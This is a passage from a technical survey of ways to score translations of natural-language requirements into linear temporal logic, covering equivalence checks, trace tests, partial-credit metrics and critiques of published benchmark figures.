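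Spot's *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* explains how to avoid the shortcut. The conversion adds a proposition called alive, which is true at first and at some point becomes false for ever. The steps at which it is true represent the finite trace. The conversion then rewrites the formula so that everything it requires must happen during those steps. For example, (a U b) & F c becomes

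alive & (a U (alive & b)) & F(alive & c) & (alive U G !alive).

The last part guarantees that the finite trace ends. An evaluator can convert both formulas in this way and pass them to the ordinary equivalence check. F G a becomes, in effect, F(alive ∧ G(alive → a)), and G F a becomes G(alive → F(alive ∧ a)). Because alive eventually becomes false, both formulas require a at the last live step, so the checker now finds them equivalent. The rewriting is easy to get wrong. According to Spot's documentation, two papers describe it, but one has a typo in the rule for until and the other omits the requirement that alive hold at the start.

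The evaluator must also decide what X means at the last step of a finite trace. Because no next step exists, X a is false there under the strong reading and true under the weak one. Roy and Huang use X for strong next, but Spot uses it for weak next and writes the strong version as X[!]. Faella reported Spot's treatment of X as an apparent bug in *Issue in translation from LTLf*, and Duret-Lutz replied that it was a difference of convention. The choice of convention can change a score. Under weak next, every non-empty finite trace satisfies F X a, because X a is true at the last step whatever a stands for. F X a and F X b are then equivalent, so a translator that picked the wrong proposition would be scored as correct.

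### Results from NeuroNL2LTL and LTLGuard

Quansah and Bonnah tested their system, NeuroNL2LTL, on a held-out tenth of about 219,000 requirements from thirteen domains. The last column is the share of equivalent outputs divided by the share of valid ones.

| System | Valid | Equivalent to reference | Equivalent among valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
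| GPT-4o, five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, five examples | 74.6% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| Basic neural translator, same training data | 82.4% | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| NL2TL | 58.7% | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Lang2LTL | 41.2% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| CopyNet-LTL | 38.9% | 1.4% | 3.6% |

Without examples in the prompt, the three general-purpose models scored between 7.1% and 9.2%. These models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The last three systems were at a disadvantage because they were built for simpler commands, mostly for robots, without descriptions of the propositions. None of the low scores can be explained by equivalent formulas being written differently, but an output still fails if it names its propositions differently from the reference.

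Validity and equivalence are sensitive to different parts of the system. When Quansah and Bonnah removed the descriptions of the propositions, validity fell only from 93.7% to 92.8%, but equivalence fell from 27.8% to 19.3%. When they instead removed the grammar constraint on the model's output, validity fell further, to 86.8%, and equivalence fell less, to 25.3%.

Andresel and colleagues found the same separation in smaller models. LTLGuard restricts the model to grammatical output, retrieves similar translated examples for the prompt, and returns parser errors to the model. The full version also includes the grammar in the prompt. Each cell gives the share of valid outputs, then the share equivalent to the reference.

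| Model | Model alone | LTLGuard without grammar in prompt | Full LTLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7%, 68.5% | 97.1%, 78.6% | 98.5%, 74.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 51.4%, 31.4% | 92.8%, 64.2% | 92.8%, 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0%, 7.1% | 78.5%, 40.0% | 92.8%, 38.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini-4B | 47.1%, 24.2% | 91.4%, 64.2% | 92.8%, 35.7% |

Choosing a version of the system by validity alone would have meant picking one that gets fewer translations right. Mistral-7B's best equivalence score, 40.0%, and its best validity score, 92.8%, come from different versions. For all four models, adding the grammar to the prompt lowered equivalence, while validity stayed the same or rose. Mistral-7B translated only one fewer of the 70 requirements correctly, but Phi-3 went from 45 correct translations to 25.

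The gap between the validity and equivalence scores is the share of outputs that are valid but not equivalent to the reference. A large gap shows that validity is a poor guide to correctness, but it does not show that a translator is getting worse. Mistral-7B's gap grew from about 3 percentage points when the model was used alone to about 54 with the full system, mainly because sentences that had produced unreadable strings now produced readable but wrong formulas. Filtering out contradictions and tautologies closes little of the gap. Quansah and Bonnah report that 71.6% of their system's wrong outputs pass such a filter, and the pass rates elsewhere in their paper imply about 81%.

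The gap also does not show how often a translator misunderstood the sentence. The check only compares formulas with the reference, although Quansah and Bonnah describe the gap as formulas that do not capture the intended meaning. One requirement that Andresel and colleagues used is that the system shall eventually reach a safe state. The reference is G F safe, which requires the system to be safe again and again. The output was F safe, which the check marks wrong even though it is arguably the more literal translation. Andresel and colleagues also tested LTLGuard on 36 difficult sentences from an earlier benchmark, after removing stored examples that resembled the test sentences. It matched the reference meaning on 18, and on 23 when they also accepted other plausible readings.

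### An all-or-nothing verdict

The main objection to the equivalence score is that every wrong formula gets zero, however small the error. Output 5 differs from the reference formula only when the robot first reaches A and B at the same step, whereas output 4 reverses the order of the visits. Both score zero, as would a formula about a different task. When Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong outputs that had passed their filter, they attributed 41% to misplaced scope, such as (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r), and 28% to confusion between similar operators, most often weak until for until. In their scope example, the output entails the intended formula, so any system that satisfies the output also meets the original requirement. The output still scores zero because it is too strict and rejects traces such as p, q that the intended formula allows.

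Equivalence scores tend to fall as formulas get longer, even when the translator is equally accurate on each part. If it gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a five-part formula right 59% of the time and a ten-part formula right 35% of the time. A low score can therefore come from a translator that is nearly right on most long requirements or from one that gets them badly wrong, and developers may see little change in the score as accuracy on the parts improves.

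Defenders of the score can reply that a nearly correct formula is of little use in verification. If an output is too weak by a single trace, a model checker may pass a design that allows exactly the behaviour the requirement was meant to exclude. The check also produces more information than the score reports, because its two emptiness tests show whether the output is too strong, too weak or neither. Some researchers score entailment for this reason.

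A distinguishing trace shows what the mistake would mean in practice. Roy and Huang use such traces to question people who cannot write formulas. In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery happen at some point after every pickup. The trace pickup, pickup, deliver satisfies this candidate but not the correct formula, so a user who rejects the trace rules out the candidate without reading any logic. In experiments with a simulated user, the method identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every candidate. Beyond the initial labelled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when traces could contain any sequence of events, and 2.5 when they had to be possible in a given environment.

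## The case for testing formulas on example traces

A trace test scores a formula by the behaviour it allows. The evaluator collects some traces that obey the instruction and some that break it. The formula passes if every trace in the first group satisfies it and every trace in the second violates it. For "Go to A, but only after visiting B", the trace B, A obeys the instruction and the trace A, B breaks it.

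Testing on example traces suits instructions that have several defensible translations. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) reports that some requirements for a medical ventilator had as many as 64 plausible formal readings. A reference formula expresses only one reading, whereas traces can test what the readings have in common. For example, the three readings of "every request is followed by a grant" differ on when the grant must come. A trace with one request at the first step and grants at the first two steps satisfies all three, and a trace with a request and no grant violates all three. An evaluator can use both traces without deciding which reading is right.

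Traces may also be easier for people to judge than formulas. Mendoza and colleagues argue that it is often easier to decide whether one trace is allowed than whether a formula captures every allowed trace, and that inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing it. For example, someone who doesn't know the until operator can still tell whether a robot that went to the bank and then to the shop followed its instructions.

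Some texts have no reference formulas. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) translated sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each. Their system gets formulas from several language models, finds traces on which the formulas disagree, and checks those traces against the legal text to decide how each formula should change. For 89 of the 106 sections they reviewed, the system produced a formula that met a necessary condition for correctness. A wrong formula can also meet such a condition, so the true success rate may be lower.

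Trace tests also work for logics for which no general equivalence checker can exist, such as first-order temporal logic, because a program can still evaluate a formula on a finite trace with finitely many objects.

### Computing a verdict

A program can evaluate an LTL formula on a trace without an automaton. It fills in a table with one row for each subformula and one column for each step, starting with the propositions and working from right to left. The table below shows the result for the trace A, B, A.

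| Subformula | Step 0: {A} | Step 1: {B} | Step 2: {A} | Step 3 onwards: ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F A | true | true | true | false |
| ¬A U B | false | true | false | false |
| F A ∧ (¬A U B), the reference | false | true | false | false |
| B ∧ F A | false | true | false | false |
| F(B ∧ F A), output 3 | true | true | false | false |

The verdict is the entry at step 0, so the trace violates the reference formula and satisfies output 3. Each entry for ¬A U B depends only on that step and the entry to its right, by the equation for until. The last column stands for a step that repeats forever, and B never holds from then on, so ¬A U B is false there. If the trace ends in a longer cycle, the program evaluates the cycle twice so that a later B can affect earlier steps. The computation grows with the number of subformulas times the number of listed steps, so long formulas don't cause the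 timeouts that can affect an equivalence check.

### VLTL-Bench

English and colleagues released the VLTL-Bench dataset in 2025 with *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*. Each item in the dataset comes with traces. The dataset has three state spaces, each with its own list of actions and objects.

| State space | Actions | Items | Different formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
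| Warehouse | Search for, pick up or deliver an item; wait; get help | 7,457 | 5,991 |
| Traffic Light | Change a light's colour; record or photograph something; get help | 7,319 | 6,196 |
| Search and Rescue | Talk to or aid a person; record, photograph or avoid something; go home; get help | 7,304 | 5,425 |

For each of their 43 formula templates, English and colleagues wrote one template for a satisfying trace and one for a violating trace. To make each item, a program picks a formula template, draws actions and objects from the state space, and inserts them into the sentence, the formula and both traces. GPT-4o then removes items whose sentences make no sense.

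The traces test whether a translator has matched phrases to the right conditions, as well as whether its formula has the right structure. In one Warehouse item, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" corresponds to deliver(bench, loading_dock). Suppose the instruction is that this must eventually happen, but a translator writes F deliver(chair, loading_dock). The satisfying trace contains a delivery of the bench and none of a chair, so it violates the translator's formula and reveals the mistake. The violating trace also violates this formula, as it should, but only because it contains no delivery of a chair. A formula therefore has to give the right result on both traces to count as correct. A formula that every trace satisfies would score 100% on the satisfying traces alone, but 0% when both results must be right.

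English and colleagues tested NL2TL and two systems that prompt general-purpose language models, NL2LTL and nl2spec. They gave each system sentences with the correct placeholders, then had a GPT model match the placeholders to conditions. They used two prompts for this step, one with nine worked examples from all three state spaces and one with three examples and a description of the relevant state space. The table gives the percentage of outputs with the correct verdict. Each cell lists the results for Search and Rescue, Traffic Light and Warehouse, in that order.

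| System | Matching prompt | Satisfying trace | Violating trace | Both traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL | Nine examples | 61.6, 64.6, 52.4 | 61.4, 60.2, 58.6 | 35.4, 38.4, 26.2 |
| NL2LTL | Description | 1.06, 61.8, 12.4 | 32.0, 59.2, 36.2 | 7.4, 36.6, 9.8 |
| nl2spec | Nine examples | 47.4, 47.2, 46.0 | 48.0, 46.0, 44.2 | 34.8, 33.6, 29.6 |
| nl2spec | Description | 34.0, 40.2, 32.0 | 36.4, 41.8, 34.6 | 21.0, 28.2, 19.0 |
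| NL2TL | Nine examples | 75.0, 80.2, 71.4 | 79.4, 80.6, 74.8 | 54.4, 60.8, 46.2 |
| NL2TL | Description | 27.5, 72.6, 33.3 | 50.8, 76.3, 52.4 | 22.1, 54.5, 23.5 |

The 1.06% figure for NL2LTL on Search and Rescue must be wrong. Every output that passes both traces also passes the satisfying one, so the pass rate on the satisfying trace cannot be lower than the 7.4% pass rate on both. The figure is probably a misprint for 10.6%.

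The figures for NL2TL with nine examples also show what kind of mistake the system makes. The share of outputs that passed at least one trace is the score on satisfying traces plus the score on violating traces, minus the score on both. For Search and Rescue, this is 75.0 + 79.4 − 54.4 = 100%, and the other two state spaces also give exactly 100%. Every wrong output therefore passed only one trace, which means it got the same verdict on both. Wrong matches would produce this pattern, because a formula about a condition that appears on neither trace has the same truth value on both. NL2TL's lifted translations were all correct on these datasets, which also points to the matching step. By the same calculation, about 40% of nl2spec's outputs failed both traces. Unreadable formulas would fail both, but the paper does not report how many there were.

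The results of English and colleagues give little independent support for their conclusion that trace verdicts can replace comparison with a reference formula. The paper also reports end-to-end accuracies for the three systems, and eight of the nine figures are identical to the scores on both traces with the nine-example prompt. The ninth is 60.1% rather than 60.8%. The two sets of figures probably come from the same test, so their agreement is not evidence that two different tests give the same results.

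The Warehouse results suggest that the traces may be too lenient. With nine examples in the prompt, no GPT model matched all the placeholders correctly in more than 7.8% of Warehouse items, yet 46.2% of NL2TL's outputs passed both traces. Some of the gap may come from a stricter standard for matches, since the recorded answers include the phrases' wording as well as the conditions. But two traces can also miss errors. If an instruction requires at least one of three actions at every step, and the satisfying trace uses only the first action, a translator can get the other two wrong and still pass.

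### What a sample of traces misses

If the traces have the right labels, every output equivalent to the reference formula passes. A wrong output also passes if no trace in the set distinguishes it from the reference. The pass rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of equivalent outputs, and exact match gives a lower bound.

How loose the upper bound is depends on the traces. Suppose that a random generator produces them independently, and that a share p of the traces it can produce distinguish an output from the reference. One trace misses the difference with probability 1 − p, so n traces all miss it with probability

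(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 100, this is about 37%. Reducing it to below 5% takes 299 traces.

The share p depends on the generator as well as on the two formulas. Output 5 differs from the reference formula only when the first visits to A and B coincide. Suppose that A and B each hold at any given step with probability q, independently of each other and of other steps. At the first step where either holds, the probability that both hold is

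q² / (1 − (1 − q)²) = q / (2 − q).

If q is 50%, a third of the traces distinguish the two formulas, so a handful of traces will almost certainly expose output 5. If q is 2%, only about 1% of traces distinguish them.

Making the propositions more frequent does not always help. Suppose the reference is G A, a translator returns G B, and the generator produces ten-step finite traces in which A and B are each true at each step with an independent probability of 50%. Each formula is then true of only about one trace in 1,024, so both are false on nearly every trace, and only about 0.2% of traces distinguish them. A test on 100 traces would have about an 82% chance of missing the difference and scoring the translation as correct, even though it concerns the wrong proposition.

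Adding more traces does not help if the generator cannot produce any that distinguish the two formulas. Many robot simulators record one location per step, so the first visits to A and B can never coincide, and the reference formula and output 5 always get the same verdict. This is harmless if A and B are separate rooms, but it hides a real difference if B is a café inside station A.

A different problem is that a trace may stop too early to show whether a formula holds. No finite prefix, meaning the start of a trace whose continuation is unknown, can refute F A, because the robot could still reach A at the next step. Similarly, no finite prefix can confirm G A, and none can confirm or refute G F A. F A is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, while G A is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. The reference formula of the running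 example combines the two kinds. A prefix in which the robot reaches A before B refutes the formula, but a prefix in which the robot has visited B and not yet A neither confirms nor refutes it.

An evaluator can fill this gap by stating how the trace continues, for instance with a repeating cycle. The trace cycle{!A}, where A is false forever, violates F A. The evaluator can also treat the end of the trace as the end of the task and use finite-trace semantics, but some formulas then have no satisfying traces. Saha and colleagues give the example of a formula that requires φ to hold now and, whenever it holds, to be false at the next step and true at the one after. On infinite traces, φ can alternate forever. On a finite trace, each occurrence of φ requires φ to hold again two steps later, so no trace satisfies the formula. VLTL-Bench has items that require something to happen "infinitely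 often". It evaluates formulas by turning each trace into a small transition system for a model checker, so the result for these items depends on how that system continues after the last listed step.

### Choosing the traces

These sampling errors are a reason to choose traces carefully. A small set chosen to expose likely mistakes can do much better. The table gives the verdicts of the running example's formulas on four traces.

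| Formula | B, A | A, B | A, B, A | A and B together at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, outputs 1 and 2 | satisfied | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Output 3 | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Output 4 | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Output 5 | satisfied | violated | violated | violated |

The first two traces are the obvious pair to write for this instruction, but they catch only output 4, while the last two catch all three wrong outputs. Each pair has one satisfying and one violating trace, so a benchmark could store either pair just as easily.

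Researchers who evaluate generated database queries have automated this kind of choice. Two queries in SQL, the usual query language, are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this in general, so Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, compare results on a chosen set of databases. They first make small changes to the reference query, such as replacing ≥ with > or dropping a condition, to produce an average of 94 "neighbour" queries. They then generate 1,000 random databases for each database layout and keep one only if it distinguishes the reference from a neighbour that no previously kept database does. This leaves an average of 42 databases per query. The full set of random databases distinguishes more than 99% of the neighbours from the reference, and most of the remaining neighbours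 were equivalent to it.

The test used the outputs of 21 systems. Checking results on only the benchmark's own database accepted an average of 6.5% of queries that the larger test suite rejected, rising to 11.0% for the hardest questions. Comparing the queries' clauses without regard to order wrongly rejected 2.6% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Zhong and colleagues examined 100 queries that the suite accepted and the clause comparison rejected, and found all 100 equivalent to the reference.

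The method still misses rare differences. One neighbour query replaces "younger than the average dog" with "no older than the average dog", and no random database contained a dog of exactly average age. Random databases can also be unrealistic. If a database records that team A scored more points but did not win, two queries that are equivalent in real basketball can return different results.

For LTL, the method would not need random search, because an equivalence checker can directly produce a distinguishing trace for each neighbour. Swapping the letters inside the until gives output 4, which the trace B, A distinguishes from the reference. Replacing U with W gives output 2, which the checker would show is equivalent to the reference. But an evaluator who has both a reference formula and a checker could just test the outputs for equivalence. Chosen traces are more useful when there is no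 reference formula and a person has to decide what the sentence means.

### ARTEMIS

Mendoza and colleagues built ARTEMIS for this situation. It produces many candidate formulas for a requirement and uses a person's verdicts on traces to eliminate them. It works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the requirement into parts and translates each part into several candidates in structured English, a restricted language whose full sentences each correspond to a fixed LTL formula.
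2. The user checks that the parts together preserve the meaning of the original sentence.
3. For each candidate part, the program derives a short formula that captures what the part contributes. Traces for this formula mention fewer propositions than traces for the whole requirement.
4. The program shows the user a trace that some candidates allow and others forbid, and removes the candidates that disagree with the user's answer. It repeats this until no trace distinguishes the candidates that remain.

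The choice of trace in the last step determines how many questions the user has to answer. LTLTalk, an earlier system, finds a trace that distinguishes the two most likely candidates. Each answer is certain to remove only one formula, so n candidates can require n − 1 questions. ARTEMIS instead looks for the trace t with the largest value of

min(number of candidates that allow t, number that forbid t).

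If half the remaining candidates allow each trace shown and half forbid it, either answer removes half of them, and about log₂ n questions are enough to choose among n candidates. Suppose the candidates are the reference formula and outputs 3, 4 and 5. The reference and output 5 forbid the trace A, B, A, while outputs 3 and 4 allow it. A user who rejects this trace needs only one more, with A and B together at the first step, to choose between the reference and output 5.

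An even split is not always possible. If no trace satisfies more than one candidate, rejecting a trace removes at most one formula. Mendoza and colleagues prove that the fraction of all possible candidate sets with this problem approaches zero as n grows. The proof weights every set equally, but candidates for the same sentence are likely to overlap in particular ways, so the experiments are better evidence of how many questions people would face.

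The experiments used 218 requirements from five datasets. For each requirement, every system produced ten candidate formulas and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. The last two columns show ARTEMIS's accuracy divided by that of the best competing method.

| Dataset | Subject | Requirements | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Medical ventilator | 121 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
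| Robotics | Robots in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| LMCPS | Aviation | 15 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DeepSTL | Driving, robotics and electronics | 14 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Thales | Indoor positioning | 22 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| All five | | 218 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

The headline figure of 1.57 times the accuracy is therefore the Gemini result. It measures the translation into structured English, before any user sees a trace, and the score is itself an equivalence check against a list of acceptable formulas.

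The second headline figure, up to 10.83 times less validation effort, does measure the traces, comparing how many a user must inspect with ARTEMIS and with LTLTalk, given the same candidates. ARTEMIS reduced the number by an average factor of 1.74, or 2.52 for requirements with more than ten candidates. The longest series of questions fell from 93 traces to 11. ARTEMIS's traces also contained fewer propositions (3.33 on average) but were slightly longer (3.1 steps, against 2.61 for LTLTalk).

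Traces can help a user choose only among the candidate formulas. For about 14% of the requirements, the language model had produced no plausible formula after 1,000 attempts. Mendoza and colleagues added formulas written by experts so that every set contained at least one good candidate. Without these additions, a user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a wrong formula.

The users in these experiments were also simulated. A program accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so it never misread one. The results show how many questions a perfectly reliable user would need, but not how often a person who does not know LTL would answer correctly. One wrong answer can permanently remove the right formula. If a person has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each trace, the probability of answering 11 questions without a mistake is about 57%, and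 for 93 questions it is less than 1%.

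## The case for partial credit

Exact match, equivalence checks and trace tests all mark each output as right or wrong. Partial-credit scores measure how far a wrong output is from the reference formula, or in which direction it errs. These scores matter most when a person will correct the outputs. An equivalence check gives zero to both output 4 of the running example and a formula about a different task, but an engineer can fix output 4 by swapping two letters and would have to rewrite the other formula.

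Partial credit can also help developers find what to repair. If most wrong outputs are too weak, the translator is probably leaving out conditions. If most are too strong, it is probably adding conditions that the sentence doesn't contain. If the operators are right but the propositions are wrong, the fault is probably in how it matches phrases to the things they refer to.

### Overlap and edit distance

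The simplest partial-credit scores compare the symbols in the two formulas. Token-set Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that the formulas share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

J = |S ∩ R| / |S ∪ R|,

where S is the set of tokens in the output and R is the set in the reference. Using the same fraction for operators alone, or for propositions alone, gives a measure of operator agreement or proposition agreement. Edit distance also takes order into account. It is the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference.

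The table applies these scores to the running example in prefix notation, where the reference formula is & F A U ! A B.

| Output | Prefix tokens | Equivalent to reference | Token-set Jaccard | Operator Jaccard | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | & U ! A B F A | Yes | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | & F A W ! A B | Yes | 5/7 (0.71) | 3/5 (0.60) | 1 |
| 3 | F & B F A | No | 4/6 (0.67) | 2/4 (0.50) | 5 |
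| 4 | & F A U ! B A | No | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | & F A U ! A & B ! A | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Output 4 reverses the order of the visits but gets a perfect Jaccard score, because it contains the same six distinct symbols as the reference. Output 2 is correct but scores 5/7, because it has W where the reference has U, so the two formulas share only five of seven distinct symbols. Proposition agreement is 1 for all five outputs, since each contains A and B. Counting repeated tokens separately lowers output 5's Jaccard score to 0.70 but leaves output 4's at 1.

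Edit distance does penalise output 4, but it also puts output 1, which is correct, further from the reference than outputs 4 and 5. An evaluator can avoid this by checking equivalence first and computing edit distance only for the outputs that fail. The distance then roughly estimates repair effort, but not how much harm an error would do. Output 4 has the smallest distance of the wrong outputs, even though it sends the robot to the two places in the wrong order.

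### Jaccard and equivalence scores in NatSGD

An early comparison shows that overlap can also rank whole systems wrongly. For *NatSGD*, Shrestha, Zha and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,143 commands that 18 people gave to a simulated kitchen robot through speech and gestures. LTL experts wrote a reference formula for each command. The researchers trained two language models, BART and T5, to produce the formula from speech, gestures or both. They reported Jaccard similarity and a "Spot score", the share of outputs equivalent to the reference when checked with the Spot library.

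| Model | Input | Jaccard similarity | Spot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Speech | 0.934 | 0.434 |
| BART | Gestures | 0.922 | 0.299 |
| BART | Both | 0.944 | 0.588 |
| T5 | Speech | 0.917 | 0.299 |
| T5 | Gestures | 0.948 | 0.244 |
| T5 | Both | 0.961 | 0.507 |

With both speech and gestures as input, T5 has the higher Jaccard similarity, but BART gets more formulas right. For T5, gestures alone also give a higher similarity than speech alone, but fewer equivalent formulas. Each model does best on both scores when speech and gestures are combined.

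All six Jaccard scores lie between 0.917 and 0.961, while the Spot scores range from 0.244 to 0.588. Long formulas help explain the gap. The reference formula for "Cut that into slices", said while pointing at a carrot, has ten different propositions and five different operators. If a model replaced the proposition for a carrot in pieces with one for a whole carrot, the two formulas would still share 14 of 16 symbols, for a similarity of 0.875, although the output would no longer require the robot to slice anything.

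### One-way entailment

Entailment gives partial credit regardless of how a formula is written. An evaluator can count outputs that the reference entails, which are at least as weak as the reference, or outputs that entail it, which are at least as strong. Outputs 1 and 2 pass both tests. Output 3 passes only the first, output 5 passes only the second, and output 4 passes neither.

*FVEval* (2024), a benchmark for verifying digital hardware, gives credit for some answers that are not equivalent to the reference. Its human-written part has 79 assertions, which are formal statements about how a circuit should behave. A function built on the verification tool Jasper tests whether a model's assertion is equivalent to the expert's, and whether either implies the other. A relaxed score also accepts one-way implication, which the paper calls partial equivalence, to give more detail than equivalence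 alone.

It matters whether an incorrect formula is too weak or too strong, and the consequences of each error depend on how the formula is used. If the formula states what a design must do, one that is too weak can let a fault through, and one that is too strong can raise a false alarm. If it states an assumption about the environment, the risks are reversed, and an engineer who assumes too much may approve a design that fails when the environment behaves differently.

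One-way entailment scores are easy to game. Every trace satisfies the formula "true", so every reference entails it, and a translator that always returns "true" scores 100% when the test is whether the reference entails the translation. No trace satisfies "false", so "false" entails every reference, and a translator that always returns "false" scores 100% on the reverse test. A score that accepts entailment in either direction gives both translators full marks.

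Rejecting contradictions and tautologies still leaves formulas that are nearly as uninformative. For example, G(¬A ∧ ¬B), which keeps a robot away from places A and B forever, entails every instruction that only forbids visits to A or B. It is safer to report separate shares for outputs that are equivalent to the reference formula, strictly weaker, strictly stronger, or unrelated. A translator that always returned "true" would then have almost all its outputs in the strictly weaker group.

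### Entailment scores for seven language models

Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed use of these scores in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer models have since outperformed all seven. The main translation test used 306 sentences from the benchmark of Greenman and colleagues and 141 from textbooks and similar sources. Each sentence came with a list of the propositions to use.

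The researchers wrote three prompt formats:

- The minimal prompt gives a short description of the task and a list of LTL symbols.
- The detailed prompt adds a grammar and definitions of the operators.
- The Python prompt supplies a class for each operator and a program that evaluates formulas on traces. The model completes the program by filling in the formula, which a converter then turns into ordinary LTL.

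They combined these formats with prompts that had no examples, three examples, or no examples followed by one round of self-correction. Not every model received every format. The detailed prompt also has flaws: it never defines the "until" operator, and it forbids past-time operators but lists them among the permitted symbols.

For each output, the researchers used the model checker NuSMV to test entailment in both directions. The paper reports these averages.

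| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 24.37% |
| Reference entails output | 34.45% |
| Output entails reference | 31.51% |
| Proposition overlap | 57.2% |
| Operator agreement | 36.7% |
| Exact structural alignment | 18.7% |

If these figures have the same denominator, accepting entailment in either direction would raise the average score from 24.4% to 41.6%. Since 24.4% of outputs are equivalent to the reference but only 18.7% have the same structure, at least about 5.7% must be equivalent formulas with a different structure.

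Agreement was lower on operators than on propositions, which suggests that temporal structure is the harder part of the task. Danso and colleagues inspected the errors and found that models often gave an operator the wrong scope. Overlap scores can miss this mistake. The formulas (p U q) → r and p U (q → r) contain the same operators and propositions, so they agree perfectly on both measures.

The other experiments separate translation from related skills. With the Python prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether a trace satisfied a given formula 98% to 100% of the time, but only 61% to 64% of its translations were equivalent to the reference. Another test used 294 sentences that rephrased requirements in terms of the past. The best equivalence score on that test was 72.96%, also from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the Python prompt.

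### Reconciling the average with the best result

The paper's summary gives a best result of 72.13% on the main translation test, from Claude with the Python prompt. This is about three times the overall average of 24.37%, partly because the average includes the less successful prompt formats and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored between 15% and 32%. Average equivalence was 46.2% with the Python prompt, 32.1% with the detailed prompt and 31.9% with the minimal prompt. All three averages exceed the overall average, so the overall figure must come from a different calculation.

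Another part of the difference comes from outputs that NuSMV could not compare with the reference because they were malformed or used the wrong propositions. Danso and colleagues label these "not meaningful" and say they exclude them from accuracy calculations, but the detailed results do not always follow this rule. With the Python prompt and three examples, Claude produced 269 equivalent outputs, 145 that were not equivalent and 456 that were not meaningful. Excluding the last group gives an accuracy of 269 out of 414, or 65.0%, but the paper reports 33.29%.

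The output counts for Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash look wrong. Each model has between 762 and 875 recorded outputs per setting, although the two datasets contain only 447 sentences. Between 430 and 521 of these outputs are "not meaningful". The other five models have between 365 and 436 outputs per setting, and few are "not meaningful". A processing error may have added unusable records for the first two models. Adding up the counts for all 42 settings gives an equivalence rate of 47% without the "not meaningful" outputs and 30% with them.

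These corrections narrow the gap but do not reproduce the best result, 72.13%. The highest score in the detailed results is 63.64%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the highest after exclusions is 65.0%, recalculated for Claude. The 72.13% may come from a single dataset or a different run. Neither that figure nor the 24.37% average reliably estimates how well these models translate.

### Too weak or too strong

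By the definitions in Danso and colleagues' paper, the entailment averages show that models produce formulas that are too weak more often than formulas that are too strong. Danso and colleagues interpret the averages the opposite way, as a sign that models tend to over-specify. An output that the reference entails is at least as weak as the reference. Subtracting the equivalent outputs leaves 34.45 − 24.37 = 10.1% that are strictly weaker, compared with 31.51 − 24.37 = 7.1% that are strictly stronger. Strictly weaker outputs are also more common for each prompt format.

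| Results | Equivalent | Strictly weaker | Strictly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 24.4% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Minimal prompt | 31.9% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Detailed prompt | 32.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Python prompt | 46.2% | 16.2% | 9.6% |

Inconsistent names may have caused the misreading. The paper calls "reference entails output" soundness in one table and completeness in another. If the calculations also swapped the two directions, the original interpretation could still be right.

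A smaller experiment with Claude 4.5 Sonnet gives mixed evidence. On 56 sentences from the benchmark of Greenman and colleagues, weaker outputs outnumbered stronger ones in all six settings. On 56 security requirements, stronger outputs were more common in two of the three settings that supplied the propositions. In another of the security results, 47.22% of outputs are equivalent to the reference but only 44.19% entail it. Every equivalent formula also entails the reference, so the two percentages must have different denominators. The same problem could affect the small differences in the main averages.

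The paper also reports an F1 score for this experiment, the harmonic mean of the equivalence rate and the share of outputs that the reference entails. This score gives some credit to outputs that are too weak and none to outputs that are too strong. That is a questionable choice for security requirements, because a missing condition can leave a system exposed.

### Distances between sets of behaviours

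Entailment gives the direction of an error but not its size. *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2018) defines two ways to measure size, each a distance between the sets of behaviours that two formulas allow. In signal temporal logic, a formula can require a measured quantity to stay above or below a threshold for a certain time.

The first is the Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance. The gap between two signals is their largest difference at any step. The directed distance from formula φ to formula ψ is

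max over signals s that satisfy φ of (min over signals s′ that satisfy ψ of gap(s, s′)).

The directed distance from φ to ψ is how far a signal that φ allows can be from the nearest signal that ψ allows. It is zero exactly when φ entails ψ, and otherwise it measures how far φ is from entailing ψ. The directed distance from any formula to "true" is therefore zero, but the distance from "true" to that formula is usually positive. The full distance is the larger of the two directed distances, which prevents a translator from getting a perfect score by always returning "true".

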